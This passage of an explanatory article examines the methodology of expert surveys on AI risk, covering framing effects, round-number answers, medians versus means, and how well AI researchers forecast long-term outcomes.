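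Examples can have an even larger effect than options. Grace and colleagues describe a survey from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in which college graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the usual way. Katja Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% have such a tiny probability in mind, since they would then be more likely to enter 0% or 1%. She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once.

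#### Round numbers

As the doubled extinction median of December 2024 showed, two surveys with medians of 5% and 10% may reflect nearly the same opinions.

Small differences in wording also matter when many respondents answer in round numbers. Grace and colleagues write at one point that 51% of respondents to the control version of the extinction question gave a "greater than 10% chance". They must mean *at least* 10%, because the median answer was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if more than half of the answers were above 10%. So many respondents chose 10% that a reader who takes "greater than" literally will overestimate how worried the respondents were.

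### How the answers are summarised

The 2016 medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5%. They add up to 80%, although every respondent's own answers had to add up to 100%. Three imaginary experts show how this happens:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
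| Expert 2 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Expert 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Median | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 80 |
| Mean | 28.3 | 28.3 | 16.7 | 15 | 11.7 | 100 |

The medians match those of 2016, but they come from different people. Expert 2 gave the median answer for "extremely good", and Expert 1 gave the one for "extremely bad". Each median also doesn't depend on how high the highest answer in its column is, so the medians leave out the 60, 50 and 30 that make up much of the experts' probability. Means, unlike medians, always add up to 100 when each expert's answers do.

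Scaling the medians up so that they sum to 100% doesn't correct them. In the example, it would give the two extremes a combined 31%, while their mean share is 40%. The real 2016 answers may have been quite different from the three in the example, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

Means can mislead too, because most answers about extinction are close to zero and can't go below it, while a few are very high. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is 13.5%, which doesn't reflect anyone's view.

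How far apart two groups seem can depend on whether their medians or means are compared. The median risk estimate among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 was five times that of the AI researchers who answered the 100-year question in 2023, while the mean was 2.4 times as high. Comparing the leaders' mean with the researchers' median would give a factor of nearly seven, but most of that difference would come from mixing the two measures.

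### Whether AI experts are good forecasters

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would show only what AI researchers think, not whether they are right. People who know how to build a system don't necessarily know what governments, companies and criminals will do with it.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 of them by experts. About a third of the experts predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that expertise seems to add nothing to these predictions. Their evidence shows that the two groups made similar predictions, but not which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet come. But expert predictions often differed by fifty years, so many of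 them must be badly wrong.

According to research on expert judgement, experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting the next day's rain. They do badly on unique events, on questions about behaviour and when they never get feedback, and all three problems apply to predicting the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity.

Short-term questions about AI are more promising. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what length of software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR, which measures this, added a newer model to its chart before the survey closed, so forecasters on such questions soon learn how they are doing. But the three groups' medians were so close that experts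 could hardly prove much more accurate than the public.

Nobody has a comparable forecasting record on the large questions. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. In the persuasion tournament, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on short-term questions, but their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. This may be because specialists understand the dangers better, or because people who fear a danger are more likely to specialise in it.

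Expertise in AI doesn't imply accurate forecasts of its social effects. The surveys are still evidence against the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. Katja Grace makes this argument in the FAQ, and it holds even if every forecast in the surveys turns out to be wrong.

### Which comparisons survive

The safest comparisons are between AI Impacts' own rounds, because little else changes between them. The fall in the mean for "extremely bad" between 2022 and 2023 is probably real, as is the move towards earlier dates for HLMI. The median for "extremely good" halved from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, but both are round numbers, so the underlying change may be smaller. The December 2024 results need a little more caution because the response rate fell by a third.

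The surveys show whether safety leaders or AI researchers gave higher estimates, but the exact size of the difference means little. The difference appears in both medians and means, and it is too large for other causes of extinction to explain. The Harvard audience's answers can't be included in the comparison, because the question assumed that nobody would obstruct the companies.

Comparisons between surveys that define advanced AI differently are the least reliable. Müller and Bostrom defined a weaker HLMI than AI Impacts did. If stronger machines left less room for neutral outcomes, AI Impacts' respondents should have given "neutral" a lower probability. The two technical groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave it means of 19% and 20%. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median was 20% in 2016, and 20% again in 2023 for every demographic group that Grace and colleagues report. This similarity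 is weak evidence that the definition makes no difference, because the earlier figures are means and the later ones medians, and because 20% is also what people answer when they divide their probability equally among five options.

We cannot measure how much assuming a more capable system changes experts' answers by comparing separate surveys. We can do so by comparing answers within one panel, as when LEAP's experts judged both slow and rapid progress. The experts may still be less sure about the more capable system, which a pollster could check by asking how confident they are in each answer.
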